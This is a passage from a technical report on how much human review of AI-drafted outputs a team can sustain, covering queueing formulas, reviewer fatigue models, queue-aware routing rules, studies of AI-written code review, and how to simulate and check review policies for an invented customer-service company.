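A standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average time an item waits before someone starts work on it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to AI-assisted work. For a single queue whose items arrive at random and independently of each other,

mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × S

Here ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewers' time spent on reviews, and S is the mean time per review. The squared coefficient of variation, c², is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes the same time and 1 if the standard deviation equals the mean.

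The first factor makes waits rise steeply as utilisation increases. Reviewers can clear a backlog only in their spare time, and they have a third as much spare time at 95% utilisation as at 85%. The second factor arises because one long review delays everything queued behind it.

We can apply the formula to the company by treating the four reviewers as one who works four times as fast, taking 0.75 minutes per reply, and setting c² to 1. (With four separate reviewers, the waits are slightly shorter, about 3.4 minutes instead of 4 at 85%.) The last column of the table uses Kingman's approximation, which replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how unevenly items arrive. This measure is 1 for independent arrivals, and the table uses 4 as an example of bunched arrivals.

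| Utilisation | Reviews per week | Mean wait, independent arrivals (minutes) | Mean wait, bunched arrivals (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,200 | 1 | 2 |
| 85% | 2,040 | 4 | 11 |
| 95% | 2,280 | 14 | 36 |
| 99% | 2,376 | 74 | 186 |

Going from 95% to 99% adds only 96 reviews a week but makes the average wait five times as long.

At 2,400 reviews utilisation is 100%, and the formula gives no finite answer because the average backlog grows without limit, though slowly. If the reviewers start with an empty queue, random variation alone leaves an average of about 55 replies waiting after a week and about 400 after a year, which would take the whole team five hours to check. Limited working hours add a larger delay. Suppose the AI drafts replies at an even rate day and night, while the reviewers check them for six hours a day from Monday to Friday. On Monday morning they find about 940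 drafts waiting, which take nearly two working days to clear even if no others arrive.

High utilisation also makes it hard to recover from a bad week. If one reviewer is ill for a week, the team can do 600 fewer reviews. At 85% utilisation this leaves a backlog of 240 replies, which the team clears within the following week. At 95% the backlog is 480 and takes four weeks to clear. At 100% the backlog stays at 600 until the company adds reviewer hours or skips some reviews.

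The plan for 2,400 careful reviews therefore works only for drafts that can wait, such as replies to emails that the company has promised to answer within a few days, and would fail for live chat. Bringing utilisation down to 85% is fairly cheap on the invented figures. If reviewers spend 2.55 minutes on each reply instead of three, the catch rate falls from 75% to about 70%, and residual harm rises by about 600 euros a week. Dropping the 360 replies with the lowest risk scores would free the same time but raise residual harm by up to 1,500 euros, depending on how many errors those replies contain.

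### Errors that come back as work

Reviewers also spend time on errors that escaped earlier. Suppose a third of the customers who receive a wrong reply complain, and each complaint takes one of the four reviewers 20 minutes. The routed policy lets 165 errors escape each week, so complaints take 1,100 minutes, and the total workload is 15% more than the reviewers can handle. Even at full utilisation, they would have time for only about 2,000 careful reviews.

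Bartolucci and Vivo build this into their model. The human time that an AI-drafted task takes is

time per task = r + M × R

where r is the time spent on review, M is 1 if an error escapes and comes back and 0 otherwise, and R is the time needed to put it right. The chance that an error escapes falls with r along the same kind of curve as the catch curve.

This rework can lengthen the queue even when AI saves time on average. Let T be the mean human time per task, and use the subscripts H for work done entirely by people and A for AI-assisted work. Waits are shorter with AI only if

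(1 + c_A²) / (1 + c_H²) < (T_H / T_A)² × (1 − ρ_A) / (1 − ρ_H)

The left side measures how much more unpredictable the work becomes. The right side increases with the time AI saves and with how close the team was to full utilisation without it. If the left side is larger than the right, faster drafting lengthens the queue.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, a task takes a person an hour on average. With AI, each task takes half an hour of review, and 15% of tasks come back for rework that averages 2 hours and 20 minutes. The mean time per task falls to 51 minutes, but c², the variance of task time divided by the square of its mean, rises from 0.10 to 1.25. By their formula, AI raises the mean wait from 33 to 42 minutes for a team that was 50% busy without it, but cuts the mean wait from about five hours to about three for a team that was 90% busy. The mean wait stays the same for a team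 that was 76% busy.

A team whose manual work exceeds its capacity needs AI to bring its average workload below that capacity. With the same figures, if the excess is 10%, the team would have to use AI for at least 61% of its tasks. If the excess is 20%, using AI for every task would still not be enough, because the work would take 102% of the team's available time. This calculation counts only the time people spend on review and rework, not the time the AI spends drafting.

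A company can easily misjudge that time. If complaints go to a separate department, the review team's records leave out the rework, and AI appears to save more time than it does. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore recommend following each task after it leaves review and recording whether it comes back.

### Why busy reviewers check less

Bartolucci and Vivo also work out which drafts a reviewer should check when time is scarce. Let θ be the cost of a minute of reviewer time, κ the rate at which reading uncovers errors (the k of the catch curve), and K the loss from an escaped error. As in the stopping rule from *Counting the Bandages*, another minute is worth spending only if it prevents more loss than it costs, so the reviewer should skip any draft whose probability of error is below

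π* = θ / (κ × K)

*Counting the Bandages* applied the same penalty to every minute of review. Here the penalty depends on the queue, because a minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it. In the model, the extra delay is inversely proportional to the square of the spare capacity, so when spare capacity halves, an extra minute of review adds four times as much delay.

The threshold can therefore rise just when more drafts need checking. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows that receive the same number of drafts, but one gets a larger share of risky drafts. Risky drafts take longer to review and cause more rework, so utilisation rises from 50% to 62% and the mean wait more than doubles. The cost of reviewer time triples, and the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 30% chance of containing an error would get a review only in the workflow with fewer risky drafts.

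Reviewers also stop reading at this threshold, so a reviewed draft in the second workflow still has a 33% chance of being wrong when it goes out, compared with 11% in the first. These numbers come from illustrative settings, not a real workplace. The model allows more than one stable outcome for the same workload, and the paper reports the least congested one.

In the invented company, errors in an average reply from the routed queue cause an expected loss of 5.65 euros. If a minute of review costs 0.50 euros in wages and nothing in delay, the ideal review takes three minutes. If delays in the queue raise the cost to 1.50 euros per minute, the ideal review takes 1.2 minutes, and the catch rate drops from 75% to 46%. This can happen even when reviewers are not tired or biased. A company that measured its catch rate in a quiet month could therefore badly overestimate the rate in a busy one.

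### A rule that takes the queue into account

A company can build this trade-off into its routing instead of leaving it to each reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose such a rule for social media posts. An AI decides at once whether a post stays up, and a person may later reverse the decision. The rule sends a post to review if

β × expected loss without review ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

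The expected loss is the harm per period if the AI's decision stands, multiplied by the number of periods people will see the post. Queue length is a proxy for the delay that one more post would cause, and β sets the weight of the loss relative to that delay. When a reviewer becomes free, they take the oldest post from the category with the longest queue, after queue lengths are adjusted for how quickly people can review each category.

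Suppose the invented company sets β at 20 per euro. A reply with an expected loss of 5 euros then goes to review only if no more than 100 similar replies are waiting, and one with an expected loss of 1 euro only if no more than 20 are. Reviewers would see replies with small expected losses in quiet hours, but mostly replies with large expected losses in busy hours.

Fixed rules do badly in comparison. Lykouris and Weng consider a platform that receives one post per period and has one reviewer, who takes two periods on average to finish a review. Sending no posts to review leaves the reviewer idle, while sending every post makes the queue grow until the reviewer reaches most posts only after people have stopped looking at them.

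They also simulated 500,000 periods in which the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two. Their rule's losses stayed close to those of an idealised benchmark in which admitted posts never wait. Five other policies did much worse, including one that used the expected number of posts and reviewers in each period but not the actual queue.

The rule assumes that a reviewer who looks at a post knows exactly how harmful it is and corrects any mistake. If reviewers miss many errors, the rule will fill the queue with cases that aren't worth the delay, so the company should multiply the expected loss by the share of errors its reviewers catch. It also has to weigh delay differently, because a harmful post does damage while it waits for review, whereas holding back a reply only keeps the customer waiting.

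If the AI learns its error rates from reviewed cases, there is also a risk that it never learns about a category reviewers don't reach. Lykouris and Weng simulated a platform where half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful. The system had no information about videos at first, and the queue of text posts was always longer, so reviewers never saw a video and the AI kept leaving them up. Reserving one priority place in the queue for a post from a poorly understood category solved the problem. A company that routes by queue length needs a similar reserve for its random sample of unread replies, or the sample will go unreviewed in busy periods.

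Both papers conclude that reviewers should check fewer cases when the queue is long. This limits the damage while review capacity is fixed, but the company should record the threshold it uses to select cases for review. If that threshold stays high for weeks, the company has too few reviewers.

### When nobody reviews a draft in time

If nobody has reviewed a draft by its deadline, the company can release it, hold it or refuse to send it. It can also slow the AI down so that fewer drafts arrive. These options apply, for example, to the 600 replies left over when one of four fully occupied reviewers is ill for a week.

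If the company releases the waiting replies, customers get prompt answers, but the company loses the benefit of review. For average replies from the routed queue, that benefit is about 4.20 euros each, or 2,500 euros in total. The company loses less if it releases the replies with the lowest expected loss first. A simple timer releases whatever has waited longest, regardless of risk. Unreviewed outputs are also released by accident when nobody has chosen a default, as happened with the Tasmanian hot springs post.

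Holding the replies keeps their errors from reaching customers but makes customers wait, and the backlog remains if reviewers are fully utilised. It makes sense when the delay does less harm than review would prevent. For a reply with a 5% chance of a 500-euro error, review would prevent about 19 euros of harm on average, so a day's delay is probably worth it, but it isn't for a question about opening hours.

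Refusing means the AI's draft never goes out. This is a good default for actions that are safe to leave undone, such as a payment that the customer can request again. It wastes staff time on replies, because about 555 of the 600 drafts are correct and someone still has to answer the customers. If writing a reply from scratch takes eight minutes, the 600 replies take 4,800 minutes, compared with 1,800 for reviewing the drafts.

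Slowing the AI works best when the organisation decides how much the AI produces, as with marketing posts or code. The travel company could have stopped generating posts while its owner was away without much harm. Customers keep asking questions however slowly the AI answers, so slowing it only makes them wait before the AI answers instead of during review, unless other staff answer some of the questions.

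The invented company could combine these defaults by holding replies about refunds, releasing those about opening hours, and refusing any action that pays out money. It should decide this in advance, because the easiest choice under pressure is to let work through.

### How one software company handled the load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

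The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

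The total grew so much that these percentages hide larger changes in the counts. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a human comment rose by about two thirds, little more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so the figures don't show how many were careless.

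The delays followed the pattern queueing theory predicts. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest 10% took more than about 63 hours at first, more than 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The equivalent figure for all pull requests improved sooner because more of them skipped this kind of review. Late in the study, the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI reviewed them.

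He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is mildly reassuring about releasing work without human review, at least where other checks exist. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain, so they don't prove that the missing reviews were worthless. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much to review and how deeply, decide in advance which changes may skip review, and track the code that people no longer read.

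The pattern is less clear across other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 of them. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very active contributors caused it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis detected any AI-written changes.

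### Capping what enters review

Naito proposes that institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and journals, limit how much of it reaches reviewers. The institution fixes the hours its reviewers spend each week, say 100, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. It uses its own records to set the limit below the workload at which reviewers begin to make more mistakes. It also restricts how much people can submit. For example, the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions per person per month in 2026.

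The limit on hours protects the time available for each review, but it doesn't stop the backlog from growing. If the admitted work takes more hours on average than the limit allows, submitters wait longer and longer. The institution must then restrict admissions, for example with quotas or a lottery. If submissions keep growing by a fixed percentage each year, it has to turn away a larger share each year.

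Under that kind of growth, hiring more reviewers only postpones overload. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. In Naito's simulations, a design that combines a limit on submissions with extra hurdles for long and complex ones delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. The simulations use assumed ranges for growth and for the effect of the hurdles. If submitters learn to get around the hurdles within about six years, the design beats hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations.

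Naito excludes cases where the institution controls its own workload, such as a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis. The invented company partly controls its workload, because it can't limit its customers' questions but can decide how many of them the AI answers. It could cap review at 6,120 minutes a week, which is 85% of its reviewers' time, and apply its chosen defaults to any drafts beyond that. If the routed queue grew by 30% in a year, from 2,040 to about 2,650 replies a week, the defaults would apply to roughly 610 of them. The company could then compare the cost of releasing or holding those replies with the cost of another reviewer, who could check 510 of them at the same utilisation.

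## Building a simulation of a review policy

The catch curve does not account for the queue, and the queueing formula does not account for the errors that tired reviewers miss. In a real week these effects combine. Drafts pile up over the weekend, reviewers hurry on Monday, and by the afternoon they may be catching fewer errors. A simulation follows thousands of invented replies through such a week under each candidate policy and adds up the harm that reaches customers. The company can test a bad policy this way without sending anyone a wrong reply, but the accuracy of the results depends on the numbers and assumptions it uses.

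### Stating the decision

Before anyone writes code, the company should write down the decision it will use the simulation to make. Here, it must decide whether its four reviewers should glance at all 10,000 replies or spend three minutes on each of 2,400, and whether the risk score is good enough to pick those 2,400. It compares the options by net value and rules out any policy that keeps more than, say, 5% of customers waiting longer than a working day.

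The decision the company is making determines how much detail each part of the simulation needs. To compare two ways of selecting replies for review, the company needs a realistic risk score but hardly needs to know when drafts arrive. To decide between four reviewers and five, it needs arrival times to the hour.

The choice of metric also matters, because some metrics can improve when the work gets worse. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated software teams that write, review and release code with the help of AI. When AI wrote three quarters of the changes, the weaker of two teams released software 44% more often. But its planned releases stayed at 2.5 a week, and the whole increase came from unplanned releases to repair faults. A company that judged its review policy by the number of corrections could make a similar mistake, since a worse AI would give reviewers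 more to correct.

### The parts and their inputs

| Part | What it supplies | Where the numbers come from | Usually a guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | When each draft appears | Timestamps of past drafts | No |
| Errors and severity | Whether a draft is wrong, and what the error would cost | A careful check of random drafts; refund and complaint records | Often, for serious errors |
| Risk score | The score each draft receives | Replay on past drafts with known answers | Not if there are enough known errors |
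| Routing rule | Which drafts go to a person | The policy under test | No, the company chooses it |
| Queue | Order of work, working hours, deadlines and defaults | The staff rota and the policy | Rarely |
| Reviewer model | Minutes per draft, catch rate, false rejections, and how they change during the day | Timed trials with seeded errors | Nearly always |
| Outcome | Harm, delay and pay | Wages and customer records | The cost of delay usually is |

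Serious errors are hard to estimate because they are rare. Suppose the company carefully checks 1,000 random replies, which takes 50 hours, and finds three serious errors. The true number of serious errors could plausibly be from about 6 to 88 a week, so without review they could cause between 3,000 and 44,000 euros of harm a week. The simulation should use several values from this range.

A company can estimate review times from software records of when a draft arrives and when somebody approves it, but most of that interval may be waiting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed code written by AI agents took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the earlier half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half, while they wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the extra hours were mostly time in the queue. If a company entered such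 intervals into the catch curve as reading time, its simulation would show a rising catch rate when reviewers were probably reading less.

The catch rate is the input that people most often make up. Delegation Risk Framework's *Mitigation Effectiveness*, a web page of inputs for risk calculations, gives human review a catch rate of 85% and cites no data. It represents the uncertainty with a beta distribution with parameters 85 and 15, which is roughly what someone would believe after watching reviewers catch 85 of 100 test errors. The page gives a 90% range of 72% to 94%, but the 90% range of that distribution is only about 79% to 90%. A simulation that drew from this distribution would give a guess the same weight as data from a fairly large experiment.

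A better habit is to label every guess as a guess. Alenezi gives a starting value and a range for each of twelve effects of AI, cites the evidence that suggested them, and states that nobody has measured any of the effects directly.

The properties of a reply also depend on one another. A wrong reply should tend to have a higher risk score than a correct one, and reviewers may overlook errors that the AI makes confidently. If the program draws each property separately, it loses these connections and makes routing look better or worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to draw whole past replies at random, keeping each one's arrival hour, score, error and cost together.

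### The event loop

The program jumps from one event to the next: a draft arrives, a reviewer becomes free, or a deadline passes.

```
for each seed:
    create one set of replies (arrival time, error, loss, risk score)
    for each policy:
        start with an empty queue and rested reviewers
        go through the events in order of time:

            a draft arrives:
                if the policy selects it, put it in the queue
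                otherwise send it

            a reviewer is free and the queue is not empty:
                take the next draft and spend the planned minutes on it
                catch  = catch rate for those minutes and today's workload
                spoil  = false rejection rate for the same workload
                if the draft is wrong and draw(seed, draft, "notice") < catch:
                    stop or correct it
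                if the draft is right and draw(seed, draft, "spoil") < spoil:
                    count a false rejection
                send whatever the reviewer did not stop
                add this draft to the reviewer's workload

            a deadline passes for a draft in the queue:
                release, hold or refuse it, as the policy says

            a new day starts:
                reset each reviewer's workload

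        record harm, delays, false rejections and drafts still waiting
    subtract one policy's results from the other's
```

Here `draw` returns a random number between 0 and 1. If the catch rate is 0.75, the reviewer notices the error whenever the number is below 0.75, which happens three times out of four.

The start and end of a run can both distort the results. A simulation that starts with an empty queue understates waiting times until a normal backlog has built up, so Alenezi discards the first four weeks of each run and measures the next 52. When the run ends, the drafts still waiting have the longest delays, and leaving them out makes an overloaded team look faster than it is. In Alenezi's most overloaded case, 6.6% of the changes were still unreleased at the end, so the reported delay is a lower bound that would grow with a longer run. The plan to review 2,400 replies a week has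 the same problem, because it uses all of the reviewers' time. The company should report how fast the backlog grows under such a policy, because the average wait would depend mainly on when it stopped the simulation.

### The same replies under every policy

Much of the difference between any two simulated weeks is due to luck. The company averages 30 serious errors a week. If errors occur independently, the weekly number has a standard deviation of about 5.5, enough to change the weekly harm without review by about 2,700 euros. The simulation should therefore test each policy on the same replies, with the same errors, arriving at the same times. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) takes this approach in a simulated queue with one or two auditors. It changes the share of items that go to audit but keeps the order of submissions fixed, to isolate the effect of the workload.

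Programmers often try to expose both policies to the same chance events by starting every run from the same seed, the number that fixes the whole sequence of random numbers. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why that isn't enough. Suppose one policy reviews the fifth reply and the other doesn't. That review uses an extra random number, so every later event gets a different number than it would under the other policy. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes the same problem in simulated epidemics, where two runs quickly diverge after the first difference between them.

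Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, as `draw(seed, draft, "notice")` does above. Reply 4,312 then gets the same number under every policy, whatever happened before it. A reviewer who catches its error when given 43 seconds also catches it when given three minutes, because the number stays the same while the catch rate rises.

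Matching the runs pays off through the covariance, which measures how far the results of two policies rise and fall together:

variance of the average difference = (variance under A + variance under B − 2 × covariance) / number of paired runs

Expected harm differs by about 400 euros a week between the quick look at everything and careful review with the weaker risk score discussed earlier, where the 2,400 replies contain only 45% of each kind of error. Assuming that errors are independent and reviewers don't tire, this formula implies that a 95% interval around that difference would be narrow enough to exclude zero after about 250 simulated weeks of each policy with unmatched runs, or about 70 with matched runs.

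Running a simulation more times reduces only the noise from its random numbers. Alenezi points out that the narrow intervals in the study describe this noise, not uncertainty about real teams. If the assumed catch rate is wrong, more runs will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

The average also doesn't show how bad some weeks are. Under the routed policy, 12 serious errors reach customers in an average week. If errors are independent, 18 or more will reach them in about one week in 16, causing at least about 10,500 euros of harm instead of the usual 7,500. Alongside the mean, the company should report the range that covers the middle 90% of weeks, the harm in the worst week out of 20, and how often harm exceeds an amount it has decided it can bear.

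Simulating errors as independent makes these bad weeks look too mild. An AI that relies on last year's refund rule, for example, will repeat the mistake until someone updates the rule. If serious errors came in batches of five, the average would still be 30 a week, but the standard deviation would rise from 5.5 to about 12. Drawing whole past days instead of single replies preserves this clustering if the records contain a few bad days.

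### Choosing a reviewer model

The reviewer model sets the chance that a reviewer catches an error at a given moment. In the simplest version, the catch rate depends on the minutes per reply and stays constant all day. It can still differ between items. Alenezi's simulated reviewers detect 35% of the defects in a change of up to 100 lines, and a smaller share as the change gets longer:

detection rate = 0.35 × min(1, √(100 / lines))

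Alenezi multiplies the detection rate by 0.8 if AI wrote the code, assuming that such code looks cleaner than it is. A 400-line change written by AI therefore has a detection rate of 14%, regardless of the time of day.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes the reviewer tire. The setting is a person who approves or rejects the actions of a coding agent. The reviewer is fully reliable for a set number of reviews, and then reliability falls in a straight line until it reaches a floor. If n is the number of reviews so far, C the number before the decline starts, s the drop per review and m the floor,

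F(n) = max(m, 1 − s × max(0, n − C))

Turan sets s at 0.02 and m at 0.2, and tries values of 10, 25 and 50 for C. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews but only a fifth of them from the 65th onwards. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh. The company can allow for this by treating F(n) as the share of the fresh catch rate that remains and multiplying it by the value from the catch curve.

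A third shape has a warm-up followed by an S-shaped decline. It comes from FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, designed to divide cases between an AI and a person who gets tired. The person's accuracy after n cases is

up to the peak (n ≤ a): w(n) = start + (peak − start) × (n / a)²

after the peak (n > a): w(n) = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(h × (n − b)))

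Accuracy rises from its starting value to its peak over the first a cases, then falls towards the base level. The decline reaches its midpoint at case b, and h sets its steepness. For sessions of 100 cases from one set of medical images, Zhang and colleagues draw the starting accuracy from between 80% and 90%, the peak from between 90% and 100%, and the base from between 60% and 70%. The peak comes within the first ten cases, and the midpoint of the decline falls between cases 25 and 50.

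The two pieces of this curve don't always meet, so it's worth plotting before use. For example, with a peak of 95% at case 10, a base of 65%, a midpoint at case 25 and a steepness of 0.05, all within those ranges, accuracy drops from 95% to about 85% between one case and the next.

Neither paper fitted its curve to people reviewing AI outputs. Turan states that the curve's shape is an assumption and proposes a human study to replace it. The "Real-world Human Studies" section in Zhang and colleagues' paper applies a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading to a simulated expert. In that study, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The person in FALCON also answers in place of the AI, so a single accuracy figure is enough, whereas simulating a reviewer of drafts requires both a catch rate and a false rejection rate.

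### What is known about tiring reviewers

Records of people at work give little support to a steep decline in performance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that mammogram readers in England detected as large a share of cancers late in a run of 200 cases as at the start. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had airport security officers screen simulated X-ray images of baggage for an hour and found no drop in performance, whether or not the officers took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes.

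Averages can hide individuals who do become less accurate during a session. For their simulated experts, Mou and colleagues examined the records of 2,571 people who each labelled 200 pictures in one sitting. Only 18 were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. One of the 18 was accurate for the first 100 pictures or so, fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered completely. Neither a straight line nor an S-curve can reproduce that pattern. A company with four reviewers could easily have nobody like this, or one person who accounts for most of its missed errors.

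A simulation in which fatigue disappears overnight also leaves out slower changes in how people review. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes from AI agents. The share they approved rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rose with the number of AI changes a person had reviewed rather than with the date, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but the agents may also have improved. The data don't record which changes were faulty, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. A company can still add a second counter that never resets, try a range of guessed values for its effect, and see whether its decision changes.

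When reviewers do catch less, they may have become worse at telling wrong replies from right ones, or merely less willing to object. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of research on sustained attention, cites work that attributes much of the usual decline to reluctance. The two explanations have different effects on false rejections. Suppose each reply arouses some degree of suspicion, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for wrong replies sits higher than the one for correct replies by an amount g, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold t. Then

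catch rate = Φ(g − t) and false rejection rate = Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A catch rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of 2% imply that t is 2.05 and g is 2.73. If g shrinks by 0.5, the catch rate falls to 57% and reviewers spoil as many correct replies as before. If t rises by 0.5 instead, the catch rate also falls to 57%, but false rejections drop to 0.5%. In the routed queue, that is 12 spoiled replies a week instead of 44. At 10 euros each, a simulation that lowered the catch rate and left false rejections alone would overstate the cost of reluctance by about 320 euros a week.

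Busy reviewers may also spend less time on each draft, as in the model by Bartolucci and Vivo. To include this, the program would set the review time for each draft based on its apparent risk and the current queue. The company would have to supply the rule that reviewers follow.

With so little evidence, it makes sense to begin with a constant catch rate and then try the straight line, which needs only three numbers. The S-curve needs six, and few companies have the data to set any of them.

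### How one assumption decides the answer

A hand calculation shows how the reviewer model can affect a comparison. Suppose a reviewer at the invented company stays fresh for the first 80 replies each day. Each reply after that lowers the catch rate by 1% of its fresh value, down to a floor of 20% of that value. The reviewer is fresh again the next morning. The calculation ignores the queue to keep the arithmetic simple.

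With the quick look, each of the four reviewers reads 500 replies a day. For the first 80 the catch rate has its full value. Over the next 80 it slides to the floor, averaging about 60% of the fresh value, and for the remaining 340 it stays at 20%. The average over the day is

(80 × 1 + 80 × 0.595 + 340 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.39

Without fatigue the quick look stops 95 errors a week, so now it stops about 37.

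With careful review, each reviewer reads only 120 replies a day. The first 80 get the full catch rate and the other 40 get about 80% of it, so the average is 93% of the full rate. If the company chooses the replies at random, careful review stops about 50 errors, down only slightly from 54. In the earlier comparison it stopped far fewer errors than the quick look, but now it stops more.

These results depend on fatigue building up with the number of replies read, but it could just as well build up with time worked. If reviewers instead start to tire after 240 minutes, the time a careful reviewer takes to read 80 replies, and then lose 1% of their fresh catch rate every three minutes, the results for careful review don't change. Quick reviewers work the same six hours, so they also keep an average of 93% of their fresh catch rate and stop about 88 errors a week, which leaves the earlier ranking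 unchanged.

| Reviewer model | Quick look at all 10,000 | Careful review of 2,400 at random | Careful review of the 2,400 riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant catch rate | 95 | 54 | 135 |
| Straight line, fatigue counts replies | 37 | 50 | 126 |
| S-curve, fatigue counts replies | 37 | 49 | 123 |
| Straight line, fatigue counts minutes | 88 | 50 | 126 |
| Straight line, counts replies, lunch restores the reviewer | 55 | 54 | 135 |

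The figures are errors stopped per week. The S-curve in the third row has no warm-up and has the same floor, midpoint and steepest slope as the straight line. It gives almost the same results, so the choice between Turan's shape and FALCON's hardly matters here. The results depend much more on what the fatigue measure counts and when it resets. If a lunch break restored reviewers completely, the two unrouted policies would stop almost the same number of errors.

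Both papers count items. Zhang and colleagues add one unit of workload for every case a person handles, however hard it is, and list this as a limitation. Research on other tasks separates the possible causes of fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible reasons why doctors ignore computer warnings, work overload and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. The title of Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' (2023) four-month field study of baggage screeners, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, makes a similar distinction. A reviewer's fatigue would depend on the number of replies read if it comes from growing numb to polite, correct ones, and on the time spent reviewing if it comes from concentrating.

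The reversal affects the company's choice of policy only if its risk score turns out to be poor, because the routed policy is worth about 5,900 euros a week after reviewer pay under both versions of the straight line. If fatigue depends on the number of replies reviewed, the quick look costs about 1,400 euros a week more than the harm it prevents, and random careful review costs about 600 euros more than the harm it prevents, so no review would be better than either. The routed policy then beats the quick look if its 2,400 replies contain at least 18% of the errors, which is less than a random selection would contain. If fatigue depends on minutes worked, they must contain at least 42%, the same as without fatigue.

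### Checking the model

A simulation can contain a bug and still produce believable numbers. The first check is to switch off fatigue and give the reviewers unlimited capacity. The results must then match the formula from the start of the report's example, N × p × (1 − g × d). The quick look should stop 94.7 errors a week on average. Over 100 simulated weeks, chance alone would move that average by only about one error either way, so a result of 90 or 99 would point to a bug.

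The company can then switch the parts back on one by one. With the queue on and fatigue off, waiting times should roughly match those from the queueing formula in the previous section. Alenezi's simulated waits were 16% to 33% shorter than a standard approximation, which Alenezi attributes to arrivals that were not independent and to the approximation being rough for small teams. The simulated waits still rose steeply with utilisation, as in the approximation, which was what mattered for the results.

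Another useful check is to simulate a change that should have no effect. Buffalo and colleagues use a placebo, such as a simulated vaccine that has no effect but still makes the program draw extra random numbers. For the company, the placebo could be a second reviewer who has a catch rate of zero, takes no time and introduces no errors. If adding this reviewer alters the harm in any week, the two runs are no longer using the same random numbers for the same events. Identical results are reassuring but don't prove that the matching works everywhere. When Alenezi ran a similar test by turning off all six assumed effects of AI-written code, the results were identical to those of a team without AI.

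Once the program works, the company should vary each doubtful input and look for the value at which its preferred policy changes. Take the two unrouted policies when fatigue counts replies, and change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the quick look draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Drop per reply once the decline starts | 1 point | About 0.28 points |
| Replies a day before the decline starts | 80 | About 190 |
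| Lowest catch rate, as a share of the fresh one | 20% | About 40% |

The company can then compare these values with observed ones. In the mammogram curve that Zhang and colleagues borrowed, the rate of correct recalls fell by about 15% of its initial value over 100 readings, or 0.15 points per reading. That is about half the decline needed to reverse the ranking. The English mammogram readers, who showed no decline, spent a median of 36 seconds on each case, close to the 43 seconds of the quick look. If they had tired as the example assumes, by the 160th case they would have been finding only a fifth as many cancers as at the start. Reading mammograms differs from reviewing customer replies, and those readers set their own pace, but a drop of one point per reply looks too steep.

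Here, the most useful input to vary is the risk score, because it determines which of the leading policies does best. The routed policy needs the 2,400 replies to contain at least 42% of the errors, and Wang's probe only slightly exceeded that for one model. The company's next hours of checking are therefore better spent testing the score than measuring fatigue.

Inputs can also matter in combination. Alenezi varied all twelve effects of AI at once, drawing 600 sets of values spread evenly over their ranges, and reported the percentage of sets in which each conclusion held. That percentage depends on how wide the modeller made the ranges, and Alenezi warns against reading it as the probability that the conclusion is true. Varying the numbers also can't reveal that a rule has the wrong form. Trying 600 values for the drop per reply would not show that fatigue depends on minutes rather than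 replies, so the company has to write and run the alternative rules too.

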